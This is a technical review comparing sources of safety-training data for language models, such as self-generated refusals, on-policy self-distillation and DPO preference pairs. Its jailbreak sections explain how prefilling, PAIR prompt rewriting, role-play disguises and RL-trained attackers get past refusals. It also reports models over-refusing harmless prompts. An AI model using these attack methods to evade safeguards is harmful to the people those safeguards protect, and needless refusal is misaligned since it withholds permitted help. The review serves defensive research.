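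Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer to some prompt 80% of the time, refusal A 15% of the time and refusal B 5% of the time. Then $Z=0.2$, and the filtered answers are 75% A and 25% B. They lie $-\ln 0.2\approx1.61$ nats from the model. A teacher that gives A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time lies further away:

$$1.61+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.75}+0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.25}\approx 2.56.$$

The lemma is about closeness to the starting model, not safety. Its proof doesn't depend on the filter checking for safety, and would work equally well for a filter that accepted only answers in French. Refusal B might be the better one, for example because it leaves less room for a follow-up attack. The teacher's data would then be both safer and further from the starting model.

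Sampling directly from this model would also be wasteful, since the filter would reject four answers in five. The refusal instruction raises the acceptance rate, but it can also change the mix of refusals. Suppose that with the instruction the model gives A and B 45% of the time each. The filtered answers are then half A and half B, and they are 1.75 nats from the original model, slightly further than before but still much closer than the teacher's answers. If the filtered mix were instead 5% A and 95% B, the distance would be 2.74 nats, and the teacher's answers would be closer.

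Theorem 4.1 turns this comparison into a formula. Let $\lambda$ be the share of harmful prompts. Let $G_b$ and $G_h$ be the teacher's average excess distance, $D_{\text{KL}}(r\,\|\,P_{\text{safe}})$, on harmless (benign) and harmful prompts, and let $H$ be the excess that the refusal instruction causes. The teacher's average distance from the model minus ThinkSafe's is exactly

$$(1-\lambda)G_b+\lambda G_h-\lambda H.$$

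ThinkSafe has no excess on harmless prompts because it uses no instruction there. To bound $H$, take the factor by which the instruction multiplies the probability of each accepted answer, and let $V$ be the variance of this factor divided by the square of its mean, with both averaged over $P_{\text{safe}}$. Then $H\le\mathbb{E}[\ln(1+V)]$, and ThinkSafe's data are closer than the teacher's whenever

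$$(1-\lambda)G_b+\lambda G_h>\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\ln(1+V)].$$

In the example with equal refusals, the instruction multiplies the probability of A by three and the probability of B by nine. This gives $V=1/3$ and a bound of 0.29, while the true excess is 0.14. The condition doesn't depend on the teacher's size, so a small teacher can be as far away as a large one.

Qwen3-1.7B's own safety data had a far lower perplexity than STAR-1, which fits this picture but is only indirect evidence. The logarithm of perplexity combines the data's distance from the model with the variety of the answers, so repetitive refusals would have low perplexity even if the model hadn't written them. Lee and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens and so lowers perplexity.

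For harmless prompts, the theory also shows that filtering can change the average accuracy of the training answers by no more than the share of answers it rejects, which was 0.74% for Qwen3-8B. The limit for the trained model has an extra term, $\sqrt{\delta/2}$, where $\delta$ is the KL divergence from the training distribution to the trained model. A $\delta$ of only 0.1 nats over a whole answer adds 22 percentage points, so this second limit is of little use for long reasoning traces.

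### What happened on seven models

Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with several existing methods on four Qwen3 and three R1-Distill models. Three of those methods, SafeChain, STAR-1 and SafeKey, rely on answers from larger models. SafeChain has 40,000 examples, and STAR-1 has 1,000 that a judge model selected from a larger set. SafeKey, which is not in the table, trains on the STAR-1 examples and adds a component that strengthens safety signals inside the model. Each cell below gives the safety average (lower is better), then the average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks (higher is better).

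| Model | Before training | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 / 45.0 | 45.3 / 39.9 | 41.9 / 41.7 | 29.7 / 44.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.3 / 64.9 | 37.6 / 60.9 | 25.6 / 65.0 | 17.4 / 64.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 / 74.5 | 31.6 / 73.9 | 20.4 / 74.6 | 5.1 / 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 / 76.1 | 29.4 / 78.7 | 15.4 / 78.6 | 4.5 / 78.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 50.2 / 53.8 | 45.8 / 53.5 | 47.7 / 52.2 | 42.2 / 57.3 |
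| R1-Distill-7B | 43.7 / 69.2 | 38.0 / 69.3 | 38.0 / 68.2 | 29.5 / 69.6 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 39.1 / 67.7 | 33.7 / 64.1 | 13.6 / 64.5 | 19.1 / 67.6 |

ThinkSafe had the best safety average on six of the seven models, and reasoning accuracy stayed within a point of its starting value or rose. Tests on Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B gave similar results. On the seventh model, R1-Distill-8B, STAR-1 had a better safety average than ThinkSafe, 13.59 to 19.09 (lower is better). On StrongReject, one of the harmfulness benchmarks, the STAR-1 model gave harmful answers to 3.5% of requests and the ThinkSafe model to 26.5%. However, the STAR-1 model refused 12% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% for the ThinkSafe model, and its reasoning accuracy was three points lower.

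Training on SafeChain made three of the Qwen3 models less safe, but only partly because another model wrote the answers. SafeChain sampled five answers per prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. Lee and colleagues applied the same rule to Qwen3-8B's own answers, without a refusal instruction, and got a safety average of 21.3. That is about 8 points better than SafeChain, but 17 points worse than ThinkSafe and slightly worse than no training. As a rough estimate, the source of the answers accounts for a third of the difference between SafeChain and ThinkSafe on this model, and the instruction and selection rule account for the rest.

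The five-answer rule explains much of the failure of unsteered filtering. If a model answers a prompt safely 80% of the time, the prompt is kept with probability $0.8^5$, or about 33%. At 20%, it is kept about once in 3,000 attempts. Training therefore concentrated on prompts the model already handled well. The lemma's target includes every prompt, so a direct test of the lemma would sample answers to each prompt until one was safe.

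Swapping data between model families separates the effect of the answers' source from that of the instruction more cleanly. Lee and colleagues used the refusal instruction to generate data from Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B, then trained each model on the other's answers. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy on R1-Distill-1.5B's answers, compared with half a point on its own, so similar size didn't make the two models compatible. But R1-Distill-1.5B's safety average improved by 14.3 points on Qwen's answers and by only 8.0 on its own. In this case, training on a model's own answers preserved reasoning better but improved safety less.

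They also tried larger teachers from the same release family and judged them by the ratio of reasoning gain to safety gain. Self-generated data had the better ratio for R1-Distill-1.5B, but dividing by safety gain favours methods that barely improve safety. All these experiments train on one source at a time, so they can't show whether a mixture would beat the best single source.

Self-generated answers can still harm a model if only some of them include reasoning. When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from refusals but kept it in answers to harmless prompts, Qwen3-4B's reasoning accuracy fell from 77.2% to 57.8%, and R1-Distill-7B's safety average worsened from 29.5 to 44.4. Qwen3-0.6B, however, did slightly better on safety without the reasoning. Lee and colleagues suggest that switching between reasoning and not reasoning disrupts a habit the model has learned, but their experiment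 doesn't test this explanation.

### From fixed answers to fresh ones

Fu and colleagues argue that training on fixed answers, as ThinkSafe does, is a second cause of the safety tax, in addition to the use of outside data. Their method of on-policy self-distillation, OPSA, samples a fresh answer $y$ to each prompt $x$ from the current model and gives the frozen copy an extra instruction $c$. Training minimises

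$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPSA}}(\theta)=\sum_x\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

The instruction $c$ is to refuse when the prompt is harmful and to help without disclaimers when it is harmless. Suppose the model gives "Sure" a probability of 80% and "Sorry" 20% as the first token of its answer, while the instructed copy gives them 10% and 90%. The loss at that token is about 1.15 nats. It is zero wherever the two agree, so training concentrates on the points where the instruction would change the answer. The main experiments average this divergence with the one in the reverse direction. On Qwen3-0.6B, using only the direction shown here reduced harmful answers further but raised over-refusal by about the same amount.

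The model can learn from the frozen copy only the safe behavior that the copy's instruction elicits. Fu and colleagues measure this by the teacher flip rate, the share of harmful prompts on which the instruction turns the copy's unsafe answer into a safe one. They had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidate instructions, picked three with widely different flip rates, and trained three models with each. On Qwen3-0.6B, a mild instruction with an 11% flip rate gave a final safety score of 64.2, and a strict one with a 77.5% flip rate gave 84.4. The same change of instruction raised refusals on WildBenign, a set of harmless prompts, from 0.3% to 23.5%, which contradicts the paper's claim that over-refusal did not rise with the flip rate.

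The main comparison trained two Qwen3 and R1-Distill families, five models in all, on the same SafeChain prompts. Averaging the five models' scores gives:

| Method | Safety score (higher is better) | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| SafeChain | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 85.7 | 64.8 |
| OPSA | 89.7 | 67.9 |

OPSA beat ThinkSafe by an average of 4.00 points on safety and 3.04 on reasoning. Its safety score was higher on every model, but the margin ranged from 0.30 points on Qwen3-8B to 8.85 on R1-Distill-1.5B. Qwen3-1.7B refused 20.8% of the WildBenign prompts after OPSA training, compared with 7.6% after ThinkSafe training. In further tests on two models, OPSA also led at every training-set size from 10% to 100% of SafeChain. The main comparison used a single random seed and cut reasoning answers off at 4,096 tokens, which could lower the score of a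 model that reasons at length.

Besides training on fresh answers, OPSA uses the copy's full probabilities at each token, where SFT uses only the sampled token, and adds an instruction to be helpful on harmless prompts. An experiment by Lee and colleagues on Qwen3-0.6B suggests that the full probabilities matter a good deal. They kept ThinkSafe's fixed answers but trained on the frozen copy's full probabilities for the harmless ones. This gave a safety average of 26.4 and reasoning accuracy of 45.5%. Their own version of on-policy self-distillation scored 28.9 and 45.7%, so fresh answers brought no clear benefit there. It also took 37.2 hours, compared with 3.45 hours for the modified ThinkSafe, including data generation. Reinforcement learning with GRPO, which compares several sampled answers to each prompt, took 21.3 hours and had a worse safety average of 37.0.

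Fu and colleagues also tested their models against jailbreaks. OPSA did best against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of a compliant response and the model continues it. Success rates fell on all five models and reached zero on two of them. Against human-written templates, the share of harmful behaviours for which at least one template worked on Qwen3-8B fell from 90.6% with ThinkSafe to 61.6%. The results were mixed for PAIR, where an attacking model repeatedly rewrites its prompt in response to the target's answers:

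| Model | PAIR success, ThinkSafe | PAIR success, OPSA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.8% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 12.8% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 34.8% | 25.8% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 18.0% | 20.5% |

OPSA's success against prefilling is unsurprising, because prefilling acts on the opening tokens, where OPSA's training signal is strongest. PAIR, by contrast, can search for a framing in which the model never starts to refuse.

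The scores in the two papers cannot be pooled. Lee and colleagues used LoRA and averaged four error rates, one of them for over-refusal. Fu and colleagues trained all parameters and subtracted the average of five error rates, two of them for over-refusal, from 100. Their additional benchmark, WildBenign, shows over-refusal that the four-part average misses. ThinkSafe models refused between 7.6% and 27.0% of its harmless prompts, whereas the original models refused at most 0.5%. On XSTest, the only over-refusal benchmark that Lee and colleagues used, the same ThinkSafe models refused about 5% or less.

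### Learning from the clean version of a prompt

A refusal instruction is one way to get safe answers from a model that doesn't give them by default. Another is to remove the part of the prompt that causes the unsafe answer. Many models refuse a direct harmful request but comply when it is wrapped in a role-play. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains the model to answer the disguised request as it would the plain one. In its simplest form, this is SFT on the model's own answers to plain requests, paired with the disguised prompts.

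Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, replace the stored answers with fresh ones. The model answers the disguised prompt $\tilde x$, and a frozen copy scores each token of that answer as if it had followed the plain prompt $x$. Training reduces the average of

$$\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid\tilde x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

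over the tokens of the model's own answers. A token that is likely under the disguised prompt but unlikely under the plain one therefore loses probability.

They compared this with SFT on the frozen copy's answers to the plain prompts, so both methods learned from the same model. Sycophancy, here the habit of adopting a wrong answer that the user suggests, fell from 15.4% to 11.2% with SFT and to 8.1% with the on-policy method. Against a fixed set of jailbreaks, both methods brought attack success close to zero. The difference appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each finished model. It succeeded on about 12% of behaviours against Qwen3-4B and 4% against Qwen3-8B after SFT, and on 0% and 1% after on-policy training. (The paper's abstract and introduction give other averages for SFT, which contradict both these figures and each other.)

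SFT also damaged other abilities more than on-policy training did. After jailbreak training with SFT, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b scored below 10% on all three general benchmarks, while the on-policy version kept much of its ability. A drop this large may be specific to this model or its training settings, since the gaps elsewhere were generally much smaller. The on-policy method needs a plain prompt that the model already answers well, and Han and colleagues point out that the method adds no new knowledge.

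In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) create their safe teacher without a prompt. They compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, find a direction associated with refusal, and add it to the activations of a frozen copy. This copy refuses everything, so they limit its influence to the 50 tokens that the added direction favours most consistently. Training on fresh answers to 100 harmful prompts cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average attack success rate from 4.59% to 1.48%, with no loss in average general ability. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rate fell only from 3.75% to 3.54%. The seven benchmarks used to calculate attack success consist of harmful requests, so they cannot measure over-refusal.

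### Does staying close prevent forgetting?

The case for self-generated data assumes that a model forgets less when training changes it less. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this assumption on tasks other than safety. They fine-tuned models with many settings and measured the KL divergence from the original model to the fine-tuned one, using only prompts from the new task. Models with a larger KL divergence forgot more about other tasks, under both SFT and reinforcement learning.

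The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting was strongest in a small image experiment. A network first learned to recognise digits and clothing, and was then trained to tell even digits from odd ones, with any even label counted as correct for an even digit. Many sets of labels were therefore perfect for the new task but lay at different distances from the original network. KL divergence explained 96% of the variance in how much the network forgot about clothing. For language models, the figure was 71%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites only the 96% figure when summarising this result.

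When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the network with SFT on the set of perfect labels closest to its original output, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Their theory uses the same lemma as ThinkSafe's, with correctness in place of safety. That supports ThinkSafe's choice of target, but the two papers measure distance in opposite directions. ThinkSafe's lemma uses the divergence from the training data to the original model, while Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting is the divergence from the original model to the trained one.

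The same source is closer in both directions if the trained models are equally safe. In the example with two refusals, suppose training leaves a 1% chance of an unsafe answer and otherwise reproduces the data. The divergence from the original model is 3.19 nats with the model's own filtered answers and 3.42 with the teacher's. For any fixed rate of unsafe answers, the model's own mix of refusals gives the lowest divergence. But the gap between sources is much smaller in this direction, because most of the divergence comes from giving up the unsafe answers, which safety training has to do anyway.

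Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, present the strongest evidence against relying on a single batch of self-generated data. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then measured the average loss on other tasks, including two safety benchmarks. One version learned from correct answers by the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, another from the model's own correct answers, sampled once at the start, and a third through reinforcement learning. The table gives the loss in percentage points for the two smallest models:

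| Model and new task | Llama-3.3's answers | Own answers, sampled once | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instructions | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, knowledge | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, arithmetic | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instructions | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, knowledge | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, arithmetic | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

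In three of the six cases, the model forgot more after training on its own answers than on the larger model's. KL divergence also predicted forgetting less well here, with a correlation of only 0.52. On the knowledge task, Qwen lost 14.0 points after training on its own answers, with a KL divergence of 3.0 nats, and 11.9 points after training on the larger model's answers, with a KL divergence of 9.2 nats.

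These results seem to contradict the lemma, since filtered answers from the initial model are supposed to be the closest target. A likely explanation is that the lemma describes a distribution, but SFT repeatedly fits a limited sample from it and can overshoot. After training on its own arithmetic answers, the Llama model was about 797 nats from its starting point, compared with 71 after reinforcement learning.

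Sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the data largely solved the problem. Chen and colleagues found that this version of SFT reached about the same accuracy as training on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues sampled from the current model at every step and trained only on the correct answers. This caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, which also learns from wrong answers, so fresh sampling seems to be the main reason the model forgets less.

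Training on ThinkSafe's single batch may have reduced reasoning so little partly because Lee and colleagues used LoRA and a learning rate a tenth of the one Chen and colleagues used for their smallest models. Chen and colleagues found that lower learning rates reduced forgetting, although the models then learned less of the new task. When Fu and colleagues trained all of Qwen3-0.6B's parameters on ThinkSafe data, reasoning accuracy fell by 7.4 points, compared with one point in the ThinkSafe paper, though the two tests used different benchmarks and length limits.

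Resampling would take little time for a small model. ThinkSafe's data for Qwen3-0.6B took 0.45 hours to generate and 2.6 hours to train on, so generating fresh answers before the second and third passes would add about 0.9 hours. Lee and colleagues leave repeated self-training to future work.

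## Which source gives the safest preference pairs?

DPO needs two answers to every prompt, and they can come from different sources. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained only on pairs of their own answers complied with about 14% of harmful requests, compared with about half for models trained on pairs that combined a stronger model's careful refusal with their own, worse answer.

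### Seven ways to build a pair

Wang and colleagues used six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They took 10,000 prompts from *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a public set of safety preference pairs. Llama models fine-tuned on general instructions wrote the answers in this dataset, and people labelled the answers with help from AI. Wang and colleagues first trained each model with SFT on 50,000 general examples and 50,000 from the same safety dataset, then with three passes of DPO on one kind of pair.

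The safety test gave each model the first 100 prompts of AdvBench, a set of plainly worded harmful requests. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Answers in each pair | Which answer is chosen | Llama-3.1-8B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the model's own | Reward model decides | 16 | 14.3 |
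| Two from a pool of 11 models | Reward model decides | 30 | 22.2 |
| The dataset's original pair | Annotators decide | 27 | 25.7 |
| Two from a pool of the six small models | Reward model decides | 26 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o's and the model's own | Always GPT-4o's | 56 | 53.8 |
| A larger open model's and the model's own | Always the larger model's | 50 | 54.8 |
| The dataset's chosen answer and the model's own | Always the dataset's | 64 | 56.5 |

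The model's own answers gave the lowest rate on all six models, and prompts from another safety dataset, HH-RLHF, led to the same conclusion.

For each model, the recipes' average scores on five multiple-choice tests of general ability were within about two percentage points of each other. However, Wang and colleagues measured this on separate models trained on pairs for general prompts, so the scores don't show how training on the safety pairs affected general ability. Scores on individual tests sometimes differed much more. For Mistral-7B-v0.3, training on GPT-4o pairs instead of the original pairs gave a score ten points lower on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and eleven points higher on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

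### Learning the author instead of the lesson

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that if GPT-4o wrote every chosen answer and the model wrote every rejected one, the model can lower its loss by learning to write like GPT-4o, without becoming safer.

A theorem from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, shows why DPO is open to this, although they apply it to the quality of answers and not to authorship. Let $\pi_+$ be the distribution of chosen answers and $\pi_-$ the distribution of rejected ones, with the two answers in a pair drawn independently. The model that minimises the DPO loss is then

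$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_+(y\mid x)}{\pi_-(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\gamma}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Under the formula, any feature that is more common among chosen answers than rejected ones gains probability, whether it concerns safety or style. Suppose 90% of chosen answers and 40% of rejected ones are safe, while 99% of chosen answers and 1% of rejected ones have GPT-4o's style, independently of safety. The ratio of chosen to rejected frequency is then $\frac{0.1}{0.6}\times\frac{0.99}{0.01}=16.5$ for an unsafe answer in GPT-4o's style, but only $\frac{0.9}{0.4}\times\frac{0.01}{0.99}\approx0.023$ for a safe answer in the model's own style.

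At this optimum the model would still prefer safe answers to unsafe ones in the same style. But training may never reach it, because a pair loses its influence once the model can tell the two answers apart. The DPO loss on a pair starts at $\ln 2\approx0.69$. When the scaled margin inside the logistic function reaches 5 in favor of the chosen answer, the loss is about 0.007 and the pair's gradient weight is about 1% of its starting value. If style alone produces that margin, the model will learn little about safety from further training on the pair.

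The loss curves fit this account. With GPT-4o pairs, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, but with the model's own pairs it fell slowly. A low loss does not prove that a model is safe. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* describes three attempts at safety DPO, one of them with self-generated pairs, on two generations of its small Portuguese model. None stopped the model from complying with harmful requests, even where training accuracy reached about 100%.

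Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o pairs almost perfectly, but its scores for chosen and rejected answers overlapped in the model's own pairs. Across all models and recipes, attacks succeeded least often when the pairs were moderately separable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to very separable pairs teaching style, and to barely separable pairs containing a safety signal that is too weak or inconsistent.

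This pattern is suggestive, but each point on the curve is a different recipe, and the recipes also differ in answer and label quality. Pairs can also be highly separable for reasons other than style. A linear classifier can easily distinguish a refusal from an answer that gives harmful instructions, so accurate safety labels would make pairs more separable.

Attempts to find the stylistic feature responsible failed. Starting from pairs of dataset-chosen and own answers with an attack success rate of 51%, Wang and colleagues tried three changes:

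- matching the average length of chosen and rejected answers, which gave 49%
- removing stray formatting, such as speaker labels and list symbols, which gave 60%
- keeping only pairs that GPT-4 rated equally relevant to the prompt, which gave 53%

With 100 test prompts, none of these results is clearly different from 51%. The model may have used some subtler feature, or style may not have been the main problem in these pairs.

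### Were the labels wrong?

A simpler explanation is that many of the labels were wrong. In the three worst recipes, the outside answer is always chosen, and no reward model is used to check that it is safer. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used GPT-4o-mini to classify answers in *PKU-SafeRLHF* and found that 82.2% of the chosen ones were unsafe. Annotators only picked the safer of two answers, and often both were harmful. If the model refused such a prompt, treating its refusal as the rejected answer and the dataset's harmful answer as the chosen one trained it to comply. Changing the answers' length, format or relevance would not correct those labels.

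The same thing could happen less often with GPT-4o pairs. When both answers are good refusals, training still lowers the probability of the model's own refusal. Wang and colleagues describe versions in which a reward model labels the GPT-4o and larger-model pairs, but their full table of safety results omits these versions.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, separate authorship from labelling more cleanly, though on general tasks. They scored answers to each prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model and from a range of other models. They then built three datasets in which every pair had one of the model's own answers and one outside answer, so the two sources had equal shares:

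| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Average score on three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| From either source | From the other source | 29.4 |
| High-scoring own answers | Low-scoring outside answers | 23.4 |
| High-scoring outside answers | Low-scoring own answers | 15.9 |

Before DPO, the model averaged 16.9 on these benchmarks, so always using the outside answer as the preferred one was worse than no training, even though the scores supported the labels. Wrong labels are therefore unlikely to explain all of Wang and colleagues' findings. This result also casts doubt on their claim that the problem is specific to safety. Their general benchmarks were multiple-choice, whereas He and colleagues' tests included open-ended writing, which is more likely to reveal a change in how the model writes.

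Every pair in the first row of the table has two different authors, and that row has the best results of the three, so different authors in a pair are not harmful in themselves. The harm seems to come when knowing who wrote an answer is enough to predict whether it was chosen. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) is consistent with this. It compared pairs from two fixed models of the same family, where the larger model's answer always counts as chosen, with pairs from many models that a judge ranked. The fixed pairs consistently gave worse results, and in some settings style alone separated their chosen and rejected answers almost perfectly. Adding more generators helped.

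Resampling the rejected answers may also remove the shortcut. Pan and colleagues kept high-quality outside answers as the chosen ones but sampled the rejected ones from the current model throughout training. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following, rose from 12.7% to 37.6%, without the collapse that He and colleagues saw. As the model picks up the style of the chosen answers, its new rejected answers share that style, so style gradually stops predicting which answer was chosen. Pan and colleagues prove that, for small values of $\gamma$, this procedure is nearly equivalent to SFT on the chosen answers with a KL penalty. SFT on those answers reached a similar win rate, 35.8%.

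A source weight cannot capture separability, which compares the chosen and rejected halves of the training data. The three datasets of He and colleagues have the same mixture ratio, but their scores differ by up to 13.5 points. The bounds of Ben-David and colleagues measure how far a source lies from the target distribution, and a source can easily do well on that measure and badly on separability. In the dataset's original pairs, other models wrote both answers. Replacing only the rejected answer with one of the trained model's own brings the data closer to that model, but raises the average attack success rate from 25.7% to 56.5%.

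### How safe were the safest models?

A test with 100 prompts can detect only large differences. For rates near 30%, the margin of error on the difference between two models is about 12.5 percentage points. On Qwen-2-7B, the model's own pairs gave 27% and the pool of 11 models gave 30%, a difference that could easily be noise. The 40-point gap between own pairs and GPT-4o pairs on Llama-3.1-8B is unlikely to be noise. Own pairs also did better than the pool on all six models, which is stronger evidence than the Qwen-2-7B result alone. If the two recipes were equally good and the comparisons independent, own pairs would win all six about once in 64 attempts.

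Wang and colleagues also report a keyword test, which reverses this ranking. It counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no stock refusal phrase. The pool of 11 models did as well as or better than own pairs on every model. On average, attacks succeeded 36% of the time with the pool and 54% with own pairs. The keyword test and GPT-4o's ratings differed sharply for Mistral-7B-v0.3. When it was trained on its own pairs, 68% of its answers had no refusal phrase, but GPT-4o rated only 3% fully harmful, and the average harmfulness score was 1.3 out of 5. Most of the answers without a refusal phrase were probably evasions or unusually worded refusals. GPT-4o's judgement is the better guide to harm, but a developer who wants clear refusals might prefer the pool.

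The study has no over-refusal test, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Its table also has no row for the models before DPO, so it can't show whether GPT-4o pairs made the models less safe or merely failed to improve them.

It also doesn't test human-written data, since other models wrote the answers in the "human" recipes. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes such a test. The developers tried human-written refusals as the chosen answers, with the model's own responses as the rejected ones. They also tried refusals that the model generated under a system prompt instructing it to refuse, much as ThinkSafe does for SFT. They adopted the self-generated refusals because the human-written ones had high perplexity, made the model refuse too often and caused severe forgetting. The report gives no figures. The failure is also the opposite of the one Wang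 and colleagues found, perhaps because the report's human-written answers really were refusals.

Self-generated pairs still need careful selection. For the Japanese model LLM-jp-4, developers sampled four answers to each safety prompt and had a judge model score them from 1 to 5 (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). They paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest and kept the pair only if the better answer scored above 3 and the scores differed by at least 1. They also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so the model wouldn't learn to prefer a certain length.

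### When a model's own answers aren't good enough

A model can learn little from its own pairs if even its best answers are poor. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, ran two rounds of DPO on three models, using either the models' own answers or static UltraFeedback answers written by 17 other models. The same preference model labelled both kinds. Sun and colleagues sampled the models' own answers before each round rather than during it, but still call them on-policy. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

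| Data in the two rounds | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Static, then static | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Static, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then static | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, training Llama-3 on its own answers raised its win rate by 9.5 points, about three times the 3.1-point gain from static answers. Zephyr, which had been through SFT but no preference training, gained 5.6 points from its own answers, less than half the 12.7 it gained from static ones. But after Zephyr had trained on static answers, its own answers added 12.5 points, compared with 3.0 for more static data.

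Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. A model that rarely produces good answers first needs diverse examples to learn what good answers look like. Later it needs high-quality answers, which it can by then produce itself. To separate the effects of diversity and quality from that of the source, they also trained Zephyr on answers from Llama-3, which were better than the static ones but less varied. The Llama-3 answers added 5.4 points in the first round, about the same as Zephyr's own. After a round of static data, they added 8.6 points, much more than further static data did. Data from another model can therefore have much the same effect as self-generated data if its quality and diversity are similar.

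They also propose a low-compute test for which stage a model is in. For each prompt, the preference model compares two of the model's own answers with two static ones. If the static answers win more than half of the comparisons, the model should train on them. Before training, the model's own answers won 62% of the time for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, which correctly predicted the better source for all three. (The paper's formula for this score is inverted, but its algorithm and results match the description here.) The test failed once, for Zephyr after a round of training on its own answers. Its own answers won 58% of comparisons, but static data gave the larger gain.

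These experiments measured general helpfulness, so the stages may not carry over to safety. If they do, they could help explain why the models' own answers did so well for Wang and colleagues, whose models had already been trained on 50,000 safety examples in SFT. A developer could run the same comparison with a safety judge before choosing a source. If a model almost never refuses, its own answers would probably do worse than outside ones, and it would need outside examples or a refusal instruction first.

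### Which ratios have researchers tried?

Three studies varied the share of a model's own answers in DPO data.

| Study | Shares of own answers tried | Best share | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 0%, 10%, 20% | 10% | 4.9 points over 0% |
| He and colleagues | 0%, about 20%, 50%, 100% | 50% | 1.4 points over 0%, 2.6 over 100% |
| Li and Khashabi | 0% to 100% | 50% | 1.5 to 6.4 points over 0% |

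Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, drew each answer with equal probability from the model itself or an existing dataset, then used a reward model to pick the better answer in each pair, so either source could supply the preferred answer. On UltraFeedback prompts, a Tulu 3 model reached a win rate of 14.2% with dataset answers, 15.2% with its own and 20.6% with an equal mixture. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 27.9%, 27.3% and 29.4%. When Li and Khashabi varied the ratio and kept the total amount of data fixed, an equal split was best for both models.

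The benefit of mixing depends on the model. The paper's headline improvement of 6.03 points matches the average for Tulu 3 alone, while the same calculation for Llama-3.1 gives about 3.0. The two sources also helped with different tasks. Compared with outside answers, Llama-3.1's own answers raised its win rate by 5.7 points on mathematics and 7.0 on coding, but lowered it by 2.9 on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. Raising the sampling temperature to make the model's own answers more varied did not reproduce the benefit of outside data, because their quality fell. Keeping only the best 40% of the outside data improved the mixture further.

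Pan and colleagues used the model's own answers only as rejected ones, so their 10% is not comparable with the 50% in the other two studies. The benefit of adding the model's own data also depended on the quality of the chosen answers. When they were high-quality, adding 10% raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and 20% did no better. When they were low-quality, the win rate rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Improving the rejected answers mattered much less than improving the chosen ones, which suggests a developer with a limited budget for expert review should spend it on the chosen answers.

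All three studies measured general ability rather than safety, and the recipes of Wang and colleagues do not isolate the effect of source on safety, because they change authorship, labelling and answer quality together. To find the best ratio for safety, a developer could build some pairs entirely from the model's own answers and others entirely from outside answers, have the same judge label both kinds, and vary only their proportions. Both answers in a pair would then come from the same source, so the model could not use authorship to tell which one was chosen.

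## When do data from people or other models work better?

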